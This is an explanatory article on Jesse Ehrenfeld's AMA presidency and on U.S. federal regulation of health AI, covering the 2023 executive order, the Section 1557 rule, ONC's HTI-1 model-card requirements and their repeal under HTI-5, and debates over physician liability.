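# Jesse Ehrenfeld and Federal Regulation of Health AI: The 2023 Executive Order, ONC's Transparency Rule and the FDA

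## Who Ehrenfeld is, how the AMA makes policy, and who regulated health AI in 2023

Jesse Ehrenfeld is an American anesthesiologist who was president of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organization of physicians in the United States, from June 2023 to June 2024. His year in office coincided with the federal government's first broad attempts to govern artificial intelligence in medicine. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. In December, the federal health IT office (ONC) finished a rule on the predictive algorithms in electronic health records. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had by then cleared several hundred medical devices that use AI, and it continued to clear more. Broadly, the AMA wanted more federal oversight of the companies that build these tools and the insurers that use them. It also wanted doctors to carry less of the legal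 risk when the tools go wrong.

Ehrenfeld already knew health information technology when he became AMA president. He practices anesthesiology and is also board-certified in clinical informatics, the specialty that deals with health data and software. According to his official AMA biography, *Jesse M. Ehrenfeld, MD, MPH*, he studies how information technology can make surgery safer. While president, he was also a professor and senior associate dean at the Medical College of Wisconsin and editor of the *Journal of Medical Systems*.

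He also co-chaired the AI committee of the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a nonprofit that produces consensus standards for the device industry. In April 2023, while Ehrenfeld was still the AMA's president-elect, AAMI (2023) released a report on trust in medical AI. He said in it that the worry he heard "all the time" was a lack of transparency about how developers design and validate their tools, a complaint he repeated as president.

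Ehrenfeld stayed on the AMA's Board for a year after June 2024 as immediate past president. On January 7, 2026, Axios (2026) reported that he had joined Aidoc, which sells AI for reading medical scans, as global chief medical officer. Aidoc said in its own announcement that its software was in more than 1,600 hospitals. It also mentioned a pending request to the FDA for Breakthrough Device status, which gives a product priority in the agency's review, for a tool that reads abdominal scans. In June the company won that status for a different product, chest X-ray software that would draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). Ehrenfeld has kept his academic appointments, according to Aidoc's profile of him, *Jesse Ehrenfeld, MD, MPH*.

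Ehrenfeld therefore made his statements as AMA president at least eighteen months before he took this job. Since January 2026, he has spoken as an executive of a company that needs the FDA's permission to sell its products. Aidoc would not necessarily benefit from lighter rules. It holds more FDA clearances for computer-aided detection than any other vendor, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology vendor Aidoc hires former AMA president as chief medical officer*, and it may gain if similar rules are applied to competitors that have so far avoided them.

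### How the AMA arrives at a position

An AMA president speaks for the association but does not set its policy. The AMA's *Constitution and Bylaws* (2025) gives that power to the House of Delegates, which meets each June and November. Each state medical association sends one delegate for every 1,000 AMA members in its state, or fraction of 1,000, and the national specialty societies together get as many delegates as the states do. Delegates vote on resolutions and on reports from the Board of Trustees, and they can also refer a proposal back for more work.

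The 21-member Board runs the association between meetings. It is supposed to act on House policy, and where no policy fits, it follows "the tenor of past policy." The Board appoints a twelve-member Council on Legislation, which tracks federal bills and regulations and reviews every legislative question before the Board decides. The executive vice president, who is the AMA's chief executive, handles daily management, including advocacy.

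The president is one of the Board's 21 members and may take part in sessions of the House, but cannot vote there. The bylaws call the president the "principal spokesperson" for the AMA's official policies. In practice, a president can choose which invitations to accept, which parts of a policy to stress and how to explain them, but cannot adopt or drop a policy or run the lobbying staff. Ehrenfeld probably had more influence than the office alone confers, since he had been a trustee since 2014 and, according to Inova's speaker biography *Jesse Ehrenfeld, MD MPH*, had chaired the Board in 2019–20.

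The AMA's letters to federal agencies are the most detailed record of what it asked for, and they are part of the advocacy work that the executive vice president directs. One such letter, from the AMA (2023) to the head of the Medicare agency, opens in the first person but "on behalf of the physician and medical student members." Such a letter is evidence of the AMA's position, but not of how Ehrenfeld himself would have put the matter or how much he cared about each item. His interviews and speeches are a better source for that.

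The letters also draw on the latest policy passed by the House of Delegates. When the White House science office asked for views on national AI priorities in 2023, the AMA answered with its existing AI policy and the policy its delegates had adopted that June, according to the North Carolina Medical Society's *Medicare Payment Reform*, a newsletter for doctors.

### From the 2018 policy to the 2024 policy

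The AMA uses "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence," software that assists a physician, who still makes the decision. Ehrenfeld gave his reasons for the term in a 2023 interview with TechNation, a magazine for people who maintain medical equipment. He said that some people believe AI will replace physicians, which he thought was the wrong place to start. He saw more promise in using AI for administrative work, so that doctors could "detether" themselves from their computers and spend the time with patients. The term describes how the AMA would like people to use AI rather than a particular kind of software, since the same model can flag strokes on scans whether or not a doctor reviews the results.

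The House adopted its foundational AI policy in 2018 and a policy on coverage and payment in 2019. According to the AMA's *Reports of the Board of Trustees* (2024), doctors at that time thought of AI mainly as part of medical devices and decision-support software. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made that view too narrow.

In June 2023, at the meeting where Ehrenfeld took office, delegates told the AMA to study large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and to propose state and federal regulations within a year. They also voted to work with the federal government to protect patients from false or misleading medical advice generated by AI. "We don't want to be chasing technology," Alexander Ding, a trustee, said in the AMA's statement.

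The other measure dealt with health insurers, some of which had begun to use algorithms to review claims and requests for prior authorization, the approval that many plans require before a doctor treats a patient. Delegates called for more regulatory oversight of this use of algorithms and for a human to examine the patient's records before any denial, according to Healthcare Innovation's *New AMA President Ehrenfeld Stresses Health Equity Mission* (2023). Ehrenfeld added in the TechNation interview that the reviewers should include doctors with expertise in the service at issue.

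The Council on Legislation then drafted the principles, and the Board approved them in November 2023. The AMA announced them with a statement from Ehrenfeld, who said they would guide its dealings with the administration, Congress and industry. The AMA's House of Delegates had not voted on them. The Board asked for that vote in June 2024, in the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (2024), but the delegates sent the report back.

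Most speakers in the debate liked the aim, the medical news site MDedge reported, but some asked what counts as an AI-powered service and whether every tool needs the same guardrails. Christopher Libby, an emergency physician and informatician at Cedars Sinai in Los Angeles, doubted that doctors could disclose their use of AI to patients when few of them knew which functions of their record software ran on algorithms. He wanted the AMA to press the vendors harder instead. Steven Kroft, who edits a pathology journal, objected that the report left out fake research papers written with language models. A resolution to make "augmented intelligence" the preferred term stalled at the same meeting, although the AMA had been using the term in its policies for years.

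The Board revised the report to address the objections, and the House adopted it as Policy H-480.931 in November 2024, except for one item that it referred for a separate decision. Ehrenfeld's presidency had ended five months earlier. From November 2023 to the end of his term, the AMA's fullest statement on AI had the Board's approval and built on older House policy, but the House had not yet adopted it.

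### What the principles contain

The November 2023 principles begin with oversight. In its summary, the AMA called for a "whole of government" approach, meaning coordinated policy across all the federal agencies with authority over health AI, and accepted that private bodies would also have a role. For transparency, it wanted the law, where possible, to require disclosure of key information about how developers design and build a tool and how organizations deploy it. This includes how the problem was framed, what data was used, and how a hospital put the tool to use, since inequity could enter at each of these points.

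The AMA also wanted people to be told when AI directly affects a patient's care, access to care, medical decisions, communications or record, and wanted that use documented. This was the part that troubled delegates in June 2024, because hospitals and physicians would have to do some of the work.

The AMA asked health care organizations to have governance policies in place before adopting generative AI, software that produces new text or images. It asked developers to design for privacy from the start and to protect their systems against attack. It also called for active efforts to find and reduce bias in algorithms.

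In a separate passage on insurers, the AMA said that their automated systems should not reduce access to needed care, systematically withhold care from particular groups, override clinical judgment or remove human review of individual cases, and that regulators should audit these systems. Its later reports cited ProPublica's reporting that tools at the insurer Cigna denied 300,000 claims in two months, with an average review of 1.2 seconds each. They also cited two lawsuits over an algorithm that UnitedHealthcare and Humana used for elderly patients. The plaintiffs allege that 90 percent of its denials were wrong.

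The AMA wanted to limit physicians' liability for using AI and to keep to existing malpractice law. Ehrenfeld told TechNation that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the risk, which is often the developer, the vendor, or the hospital that bought the system. He also argued that doctors will not use or buy AI products if they alone are liable, and he said many companies had come to agree.

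This position is in some tension with the idea of augmented intelligence. If the physician always makes the decision, a court may well ask why the physician should not answer for it. Ehrenfeld's reply is that a doctor who cannot learn how a model was trained, or on which patients it fails, will struggle to catch its errors. That is a fair argument, but it loses some of its force once vendors supply the information. The AMA presents the liability principle alongside patient safety, but the principle also directly serves the association's members. In a later paper on the White House's AI action plan, the AMA again asked for limits on physician liability and for a coordinated approach across government.

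### Which agency could regulate what

Five federal agencies had authority over health AI in 2023, but each held it for some other purpose, and no single agency was in charge. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had set up an AI office in 2021 but had produced no department-wide plan for oversight. The table draws on the November 2024 edition of the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*.

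| Agency | What it could regulate | Where its authority stopped |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | AI products that meet the legal definition of a medical device | Software outside that definition |
| ONC | Electronic health record software that carries federal certification | AI developers that do not make certified record software |
| HHS Office for Civil Rights | Privacy of health data, and discrimination in health programs | Whether a tool works clinically |
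| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) | Use of AI by organizations that take Medicare or Medicaid money, including private Medicare Advantage plans | Organizations that take no such money |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive business practices | No powers specific to AI, and limited ones over data privacy |

Two of these agencies were expanding their oversight of algorithms while Ehrenfeld was president. ONC's rule, HTI-1, began to have its main effect on health record vendors in 2025. In 2024 the Office for Civil Rights finished a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that requires health providers to look for discrimination in the algorithms they use. The FDA had the longest experience with such technology, having cleared its first algorithm-based device in 1995. By October 2023 it had counted 692 AI devices, most of them in radiology.

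The largest gap was generative AI. A doctor could describe a patient to ChatGPT and ask for a diagnosis, though no federal agency had examined the tool for that use. The FDA did not review such chatbots because, in the AMA's reading, they fell "well outside" the definition of a medical device. ONC's rule did not cover them either, because a chatbot that a doctor opens in a browser is not part of a certified health record. The FTC could act against a company only after it had deceived its customers, and the AMA thought the agency was short of resources to do so. The AMA was particularly worried that a model that changes over time may answer the same clinical question differently from one day to the next, and that it may invent facts.

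Office software, including programs that draft replies to patients or write prior authorization requests, was also largely outside these regimes. Privacy law could still apply to the patient data in these programs, but no agency tested whether the drafts were accurate. Ehrenfeld told TechNation in 2023 that unregulated AI products were becoming "more and more commonplace in health care settings."

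## The October 2023 executive order and the call for a whole-of-government approach

In 2023 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what national priorities for AI should be. The AMA replied on July 7, about a month after Ehrenfeld took office. According to its summary for members, the association mainly asked for mandatory transparency for all kinds of health care AI, including the software that insurers use to decide claims. It also wanted standards for how developers design AI and raised concerns about bias, patient data and physicians' liability.

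President Biden signed executive order 14110 less than four months later, on October 30. An executive order instructs federal agencies to act, using powers Congress has already given them. The order's health provisions gave HHS tasks and deadlines but put no new duties directly on doctors, hospitals, insurers or the companies that sell them software.

### What Biden told HHS to do

Most of the health provisions are in section 8(b) of the order, according to the text on GovInfo. HHS had 90 days to set up an AI task force, in consultation with the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs, which run large health systems. The task force then had a year to write a strategic plan for the responsible use of AI in health and human services. The plan could include regulation but did not have to. Several of its topics were close to the AMA's concerns, including human oversight of AI output, the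 performance of tools after release and across patient groups, and documentation to help a clinic judge whether a tool is safe to use there.

HHS also had to develop a strategy for checking the quality of health care AI tools. The strategy had to include an "AI assurance policy" for evaluating the tools and the infrastructure to test them before sale and again afterwards on real-world data.

A separate safety program would deal with errors that such tests miss. HHS was to run it with patient safety organizations, which collect and study providers' voluntary reports of medical errors. The program would first set out a common way to recognize clinical errors caused by AI and specifications for a central repository of incidents that harmed someone. It would then analyze the reports and send informal recommendations to providers. This part of the order did not require hospitals to report incidents.

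The instruction on discrimination was weaker still. HHS had to "consider appropriate actions" to help providers who receive federal money understand and follow civil rights law when they use AI, for example by giving technical assistance or issuing guidance after a complaint.

Two provisions of the order dealt with benefits administration. Section 7.2(b) called for a plan on the algorithms that states and localities use to run HHS's public benefit programs. The plan was supposed to promote notice to recipients, regular checks for unjust denials, and appeals to a human reviewer. The task force also had to consider AI in benefits administration more generally, which the AMA took as a response to its complaints about automated denials by insurers. Neither provision imposed rules on private insurers.

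| Task | Deadline | What HHS had done by January 20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI task force | Late January 2024 | Set up the task force |
| Quality strategy | Late April 2024 | Wrote a strategy with frameworks for testing and a list of future actions |
| Action on discrimination | Late April 2024 | Finished the Section 1557 rule |
| Plan for algorithms in public benefits | Late April 2024 | Published the plan |
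| Safety program for AI harms | Late October 2024 | Announced the program and began consulting on how to run it |
| Strategy on AI in drug development | Late October 2024 | Drew up objectives and high-level principles |
| Strategic plan | One year after the task force began | Released the plan on January 10, 2025 |

HHS kept to the schedule. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), agencies reported that they had finished every task due within 180 days, and in October the administration said they had finished every task due in the first year. But some of this work had barely begun. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), dated October 30, lists the safety program as already established. The next day, the HHS agency in charge announced a meeting to discuss how to implement the program and take suggestions about its future, according to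 Justia's *Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality October 31, 2024*.

The same White House list includes two binding health rules, HTI-1 and the Section 1557 rule. HHS had proposed both before Biden signed the order, HTI-1 in April 2023 and the Section 1557 rule in August 2022. The order may have sped them up, but HHS could well have finished them without it.

The strategic plan came last. Micky Tripathi (2023), the head of ONC, had testified that HHS Secretary Xavier Becerra had asked him to help coordinate the department's AI work, including its work under the order. HHS's *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) runs to almost 200 pages and covers topics from laboratory research to cybersecurity. HHS states in a disclaimer at the front that the plan does not change any existing requirement or create "any rights or obligations" for the public. The American Hospital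 Association (2025) told its members to expect no immediate regulatory impact.

Ten days after HHS released the plan, President Trump took office and revoked executive order 14110, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2025). On January 23 he signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) directing White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. This put the task force's plan and the safety program at risk, since they depended almost entirely on Biden's order. The two rules were more secure because HHS had issued them under acts of Congress after taking public comments, and it would have to go through the rulemaking process again to repeal them.

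### How the AMA and Ehrenfeld responded

The AMA liked the order's content but doubted how much it would do. In its November 2024 policy paper, which misdates the order to December 2023, the AMA called it "reasonably comprehensive" and welcomed its "close alignment" with the AMA's own principles. It added that executive orders are not binding policy, so the "regulatory status quo" had not changed. The order did bind federal agencies, but the AMA's point was that it didn't require anyone outside the government to change anything.

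Ehrenfeld had taken a similar position a year earlier. Susan Morse of Healthcare Finance News, who interviewed him before a conference speech in December 2023, paraphrased him as saying that the order was no substitute for effective regulation. He wanted governance policies in place before doctors and hospitals adopt AI, and developers to make sure their products are safe before selling them.

In *Highlights of President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023), the American Hospital Association welcomed the administration's leadership but objected that the order did not specify who would sit on the task force or how HHS would choose them. It asked for public nominations. The association also thought Biden had overlooked the FDA's existing work on software, which it considered a reasonable starting point for rules on generative AI.

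The AMA most sharply criticized the government's reliance on voluntary pledges. Fifteen AI companies had promised the White House in 2023 to develop their models safely. In December, 28 health care providers and insurers, including Mass General Brigham, CVS Health and Premera Blue Cross, made their own pledges, according to For The Record's *Administration Announces Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. They promised to tell users when content was largely AI-generated and no human had reviewed it, and to track their applications that run on the most advanced models. HHS noted that keeping such a pledge would not determine whether an organization was complying with federal law.

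In its paper, the AMA complained that the government had "largely defaulted" to promises by large developers to be "good actors." That month, the House of Delegates adopted a policy that voluntary agreements are "not sufficient." The objection is reasonable, because a company can drop a pledge when it becomes expensive, and a pledge does nothing for a patient who is harmed. But the pledges did cover generative AI, which the federal rules of the time hardly touched.

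### What "whole-of-government" asks for

The AMA's alternative was a whole-of-government approach. Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI executive order delivered* (2024) used that phrase for Biden's order, but in the same month the AMA wrote that the country had no whole-of-government strategy for AI. Brookings meant that Biden had given many agencies tasks within their existing powers, while the AMA meant that the agencies should produce national rules that developers, hospitals and insurers would have to follow. The delegates' policy calls for "interdepartmental and interagency collaboration" in writing those rules.

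Insurers' algorithms illustrate the gaps that the AMA had in mind. CMS requires private Medicare Advantage plans to decide whether care is necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances, not on an algorithm that ignores them. But this rule does not apply to plans that the same insurer may sell to employers, so the same software can be subject to a federal standard for one patient and not for another. The AMA had a similar objection to ONC's rules, which require little of the company that built the AI in a health record. HHS had created a post for a chief AI officer, but the AMA thought the job was mostly about the department's own use of AI.

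The AMA wanted the medical profession and health care providers to share this work with the government. It said that hospitals and medical practices should have their own policies for the AI they buy, and that clinical experts are best placed to judge whether a tool is valid. Under the delegates' policy, specialty societies should set the standards for AI in their own fields. This would also give the AMA's member societies considerable influence over which products succeed.

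The proposal is vague about how the government would carry it out. The AMA did not name a lead agency or say who would settle a disagreement between, say, the FDA and ONC. It asked Congress to consider whether agencies have enough authority to make developers disclose information, and it said that insurers' use of AI needs new regulation or legislation, but it did not say which agency should get any new powers. Coordination does little good if no agency has authority over a product.

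In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI action plan that called for a "try-first" culture and named health care as one of the sectors slow to adopt AI. The *AMA Point of View Statement on America's AI Action Plan* (2025) welcomed the plan and again asked for a "coordinated, transparent whole-government approach." The AMA added a warning that "fragmented or duplicative rules" slow innovation and confuse clinicians, and it urged states and the federal government to work together. But it wanted "try-first" confined to testing environments, and it objected that removing references to diversity and misinformation from federal risk frameworks could make bias harder to address.

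The warning about duplication suited an administration that wanted fewer rules, but the AMA had asked for consistent national policy all along, and in the same statement it called for "vigorous testing" of tools that affect medical decisions. Still, the episode shows a weakness in calling for a whole-of-government approach, because a government can coordinate its agencies to speed up AI as easily as to restrain it. In December 2025 HHS published an AI strategy called "OneHHS," which aims for closer coordination within the department and faster innovation. Earlier that year, CMS had announced a test of AI and similar technology for prior authorization in traditional Medicare in six states, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the summer of 2023 the AMA had urged CMS not to expand prior authorization in traditional Medicare at all.

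### The Section 1557 rule

The AMA opposed one of the few federal attempts to regulate health AI that placed a legal duty on its own members. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In August 2022, HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2022) proposed new regulations under that section, including on the use of clinical algorithms.

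HHS said in the proposal that providers would not be liable for an algorithm they had not developed, but they could be liable for their own decisions if they relied on it and the result was discriminatory. A provider who did not know how the tool worked would still be responsible. HHS warned in particular against letting an algorithm replace clinical judgment.

Ehrenfeld criticized the idea in a 2023 interview. He said a recent federal proposal would hold physicians "solely liable for harms resulting from an algorithm" if they relied on it. "We think that that will be a market killer," he said. He did not name the proposal, but the reporter thought he was probably referring to this one, according to *AMA President Criticizes Federal Efforts to Hold Doctors Liable for AI Shortfalls*, reprinted by AAPM, the medical physicists' association.

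If so, "solely" went further than the text, which also covered hospitals and insurers and did not stop anyone from suing a developer under other laws. In practice, though, Ehrenfeld had a point, because a software company that takes no federal health money is generally outside Section 1557, so the government would usually have only the provider to pursue. The AMA said it supported a ban on discrimination by algorithms and opposed only the new liability for physicians. But it is hard to see how a ban could work if nobody who uses the algorithms is liable for breaking it.

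HHS changed this part considerably in the final rule, published in May 2024. It kept the general ban and added two specific duties after providers commented that they often cannot tell whether a tool discriminates, as Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* explains. A provider must make "reasonable efforts" to find out which of its tools use race, sex, age or another protected trait as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. HHS may consider the provider's size and resources when judging what is reasonable, according to the National Law Review, so it can expect more of a large hospital than of a small practice.

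HHS also replaced the term "clinical algorithms" with "patient care decision support tools." Fierce Healthcare described this as a narrower definition, and HHS left out uses such as patient scheduling and staffing. But the term still covers tools as simple as flowcharts and calculators. It also covers the software insurers use to decide whether care is necessary, so the rule gave the AMA a little of the insurer regulation it had been asking for.

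In *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, Ehrenfeld, by then the AMA's immediate past president, called the final rule "significantly more permissive" than the proposal but "still concerning," because it gave physicians new duties and exposed them to penalties. Both descriptions are fair, since the rule gives doctors who have made a reasonable effort a much better defense but still requires them to make that effort.

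The new duties are also easier to meet than they would have been in 2022. Since 2025, HTI-1 has required vendors of certified EHRs to tell users when the predictive tools they supply use demographic data. These disclosures don't cover tools from other sources, and they won't reveal every kind of bias. A model can disadvantage a group without using race, for example if it treats low past spending on a patient as a sign of good health.

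### Who should pay when AI is wrong

Ehrenfeld's objection reflected his general view that liability belongs with whoever can best reduce the risk, which he also applied to ordinary malpractice. A malpractice claim, in which a patient alleges that careless treatment caused an injury, is legally distinct from a claim of discrimination under Section 1557. In a social media post quoted by Robeznieks in *In the push for AI in health care, avoid EHR rollout mistakes*, Ehrenfeld named the developer and those who make doctors use a tool as examples of who should be accountable. He added that physicians should not be liable when information about a tool's quality or safety is "unknown or withheld."

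The argument is strongest where the developer has hidden a problem or where a hospital gives its doctors no choice. It is weaker where the information is merely unknown, because it would protect a doctor who never asks better than one who does. The AMA is more cautious in its own paper. It tells physicians that they are "ultimately responsible" for choosing and using their tools properly, and that pleading ignorance of how a system works will probably hurt their defense. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license doctors, went further and declared physicians liable for harm caused by the algorithms they use.

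Others objected in Politico's *Who pays when AI steers your doctor wrong?* while Ehrenfeld was still president. Representative Greg Murphy, a Republican urologist from North Carolina, had suggested protecting doctors and AI products from liability if both joined a program that tracks how patients fare. Sean Domnick, the president of the trial lawyers' association, said his members would fight the proposal. He argued that if the law absolves doctors, "everyday people bear the brunt of it." He also worried that AI makes it easy for doctors to click through without thinking.

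Some technology companies, which have an interest in limiting their own responsibility, agreed with the lawyers that doctors should remain responsible. They compared diagnostic software to GPS, which gives directions but leaves the driver to stay on the road. C.K. Wang, a physician and the chief medical officer of the health data company COTA, said that there is "only one licensed health care provider" in the room. The comparison works only if the doctor can check the software's output. When a model picks up a pattern that no human can see, the doctor may have no independent way to do that.

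Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, was more sympathetic to physicians. She had already examined the executive order with two colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. *President Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Mello, Shah and Char, 2023) discussed the new responsibilities that health care organizations were taking on. She told Politico that doctors "kind of get left holding the bag." Courts have rarely excused doctors because a drug label or medical text was wrong, and have let cases proceed against doctors who blamed faulty software. Mello expected that judges would have to adapt some legal doctrines to AI.

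She also pointed out that FDA regulation can protect manufacturers. Under preemption, federal law blocks some lawsuits over devices that the agency has reviewed. Makers of unregulated software lack this protection and may be easier to sue. This is awkward for the AMA, which wants both more federal oversight of AI and more liability for developers. If the FDA reviewed more products, patients might find it harder to sue the companies that make them, and more of the claims could be brought against doctors.

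The Section 1557 rule's duties on decision tools took effect on May 1, 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools, anti-discrimination compliance* (2025). The market for these tools survived, and hospitals were still using them widely when Ehrenfeld joined Aidoc eight months later. His prediction remains untested, however, because it was about the harsher proposal, which never took effect.

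In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that extended its protections to gender identity, but not the provision on decision tools. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) on June 2, 2026 that the rest of the rule remains in force, and said it would keep enforcing the protections against discrimination based on race, age and disability. How actively it will enforce them for algorithms is less certain. Around the time the duties took effect, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted that HHS had taken down several of its online compliance guides and was reorganizing.

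## ONC's HTI-1 rule and the demand for algorithm transparency

HTI-1 was the first federal rule to require disclosures about the predictive AI in certified health records. Ehrenfeld and the AMA supported its transparency requirements, though the AMA later complained that they applied to too few companies. On October 26, 2026, ONC issued HTI-5, which repeals the requirements as of December 28.

### How the rule works

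ONC runs a voluntary certification program for health record software, and companies that want a certificate have to meet its criteria. It has no general power to make software companies explain their algorithms. Companies want the certificate because their customers need certified software. Medicare adjusts what it pays hospitals and doctors partly according to how they use electronic records, and they have to use certified software to qualify. More than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians use it, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

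Certified health record software already had to support clinical decisions, for example by warning a doctor that two drugs interact. In 2012 ONC began requiring the software to also show the source of such advice, such as a published guideline. But a model trained on patient data may not be based on a guideline. ONC's final HTI-1 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), therefore requires information about how the developer designed, trained and tested the model.

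The rule calls such a model a predictive decision support intervention, or predictive DSI. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) describes the definition as covering technology that supports decisions with models that "derive relationships from training or example data" and then produces an output such as a prediction or recommendation. A reminder to vaccinate everyone over 65 would not count, because experts wrote its criteria by hand. The definition does not depend on how dangerous an error would be, so a model that predicts missed appointments would seem to qualify, as would one that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

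For each predictive DSI it supplies, a vendor has to give users 31 facts, which the rule calls source attributes. Together they make up what ONC later called a model card. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) lists nine groups of attributes. For a model that predicts sepsis, they would cover roughly the following:

| Group | What a user could find out about a sepsis model |
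|---|---|
| Intervention details | Who built it, who paid for it, and what its score means |
| Purpose | Which patients and staff it is for, and what part it should play in a decision |
| Cautioned out-of-scope use | Known risks, and places where staff should not rely on it, such as a children's ward |
| Development inputs | Which patients' data the developer used, and whether race or age is an input |
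| Fairness process | What the developer did to reduce bias |
| External validation | Who tested it on data from elsewhere, and how |
| Performance measures | How accurate it was in tests, overall and for different groups of patients |
| Ongoing maintenance | How anyone checks its accuracy after installation |
| Update schedule | How often the developer revises it and corrects problems |

For some attributes, including external validation, vendors can report that no information is available. They also do not have to give every user access to the card, only a limited set, so a nurse who sees an alert may not be able to read the card.

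HTI-1 also requires vendors to manage the risks of the predictive DSIs they supply. They must identify and reduce possible harms, considering validity, reliability, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, and keep an up-to-date public summary of how they do this. But ONC did not set a minimum level of accuracy. A vendor could comply with a poor sepsis model as long as it managed the risks and described the model honestly, so hospitals had to detect poor performance themselves.

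Vendors had until December 31, 2024, to comply, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. A vendor that missed the deadline risked losing a certification its customers needed.

### What Ehrenfeld asked for and what ONC changed

ONC took comments on the proposal until June 20, 2023. Ehrenfeld explained the AMA's position in an interview with TechNation that year, saying that doctors received "very little information" about how the AI in their records used patient data or how developers had trained it. AMA members wanted to know whether a tool works clinically and is valid and safe, what its limits are, how it protects privacy, and what its developer did about bias.

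Ehrenfeld argued that the need was greatest for tools outside the FDA's authority, whose developers had to disclose very little. He said the AMA supported ONC's proposal because it would make EHR vendors provide this information. The model card addresses most of the questions he listed, but not the one about privacy. None of its 31 attributes describes how a tool protects patient data, which is covered only in the vendor's risk management.

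Like the AMA, the family physicians' association, AAFP (2023), asked ONC to finalize the transparency proposals, but "without unnecessarily restricting access to these technologies." That concern was reasonable, because a vendor can withdraw a useful tool if the paperwork is too expensive.

The AMA also wanted patients and doctors to have more control over sensitive health data. Ehrenfeld said the AMA had been asking ONC since 2019 to make sure that certified records could protect such data, but that patients and doctors still could not direct how it was shared. ONC's proposal included a feature for patients who want to restrict the use of some of their data. According to McDermott+'s *ONC Final Rule Adopts New Health IT Certification Requirements*, the final rule left out that feature but otherwise followed the proposal closely.

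ONC also narrowed the AI provisions. The proposal would have covered a broad set of tools "regardless of who developed the algorithm or model" (National Law Review, 2023), including other companies' tools that merely connected to a certified record. The final rule requires vendors to provide a completed model card only for tools they supply as part of their certified product. This made the rule easier for EHR vendors to follow, since they may know little about software that a hospital bought elsewhere, but it also left a large gap in what doctors could learn about that software.

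ONC had written the main transparency requirements before Ehrenfeld took office, and the American Medical Association (AMA) did not claim to have changed them, so there is no good reason to credit the AMA with the final wording or blame it for the gap. The AMA's *National Advocacy Update* (2023), published two days after HHS announced the final rule, describes the AI provisions neutrally, though it uses the AMA's own term, "augmented intelligence," which ONC had not adopted.

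### The same sepsis model in different places

Suppose that in 2025 a small rural hospital with older patients uses the sepsis model that comes with its health record software. A doctor with access to the model card might learn that the developer trained the model on adults at large teaching hospitals and that it missed a quarter of cases in outside tests. The doctor would then have good reason to ask for a local test before anyone relies on the alerts. The EHR vendor has to provide the card if it supplies the model as part of its certified product, whether it built the model or licensed it from another company.

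Now suppose the hospital buys the same model directly from its developer and connects it to the EHR. The alert may look the same to the doctor, and it will make the same errors. But HTI-1 does not require the developer to provide the source attributes, and the EHR vendor does not have to find them. The EHR software only has to give the hospital a place to enter the information. If the hospital insisted on full documentation when it bought the model, the doctor may learn just as much as before. Otherwise, the doctor may have little more than the developer's marketing, unless the model is a medical device with FDA labeling.

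A doctor could also describe the patient's fever and blood pressure to a chatbot in a browser and ask whether the patient might have sepsis. HTI-1 does not apply, because the chatbot is not part of a certified record. The chatbot's developer may publish general information about the model, but ONC does not require it to report how often the chatbot misses sepsis, and the developer may never have tested this. HTI-1 could apply if an EHR vendor built a similar chatbot into its certified product to help with diagnosis, since the definition of a predictive DSI can include generative AI.

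How much a doctor can find out about the software therefore depends on who supplied it, largely regardless of the danger to the patient. The AMA made much the same criticism in its November 2024 policy paper, because HTI-1 hardly applies to the developers who usually know the most about the models. An EHR vendor can demand the information when it licenses another company's model, but this gives ONC only indirect influence over the developer. Congress would probably have to give ONC or another agency more authority to close the gap.

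### Why EHR vendors objected

EHR vendors had objected to the rule from the start. An article in Electronic Health Reporter, written from the developers' perspective, listed the decision support provisions among four parts of the 2023 proposal that needed attention. It also said that vendors would need hospitals' cooperation to meet some of their obligations, and that the Medicare agency gave hospitals no incentive to provide it.

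In April 2025, a few months after the model card requirement took effect, the EHR Association, the vendors' trade group, wrote to ONC with suggestions for deregulation. ONC quoted the letter in its HTI-5 proposal, according to the text on GovInfo. The association said that most clinicians had neither the time nor the technical background to use source attributes while treating patients. It also said it was "simply unacceptable" to impose strict requirements on certified software but not on the many other technology companies in health care.

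The EHR Association and the AMA complained about the same gap. An EHR vendor had to document its sepsis model while a competitor that sold one separately did not, which was unfair to the vendor and unhelpful to doctors. But the AMA wanted more developers to disclose information, while the vendors mainly wanted relief, which ONC could grant on its own. ONC could not have met the AMA's request because, as it acknowledged in the proposal, limits on its authority prevented it from treating similar technologies alike.

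### The case for repeal

ONC published the HTI-5 proposal on December 29, 2025. The proposal would have eliminated 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revised seven others, according to the law firm Covington (2026). One of the revisions would have removed the model card and risk management requirements for AI.

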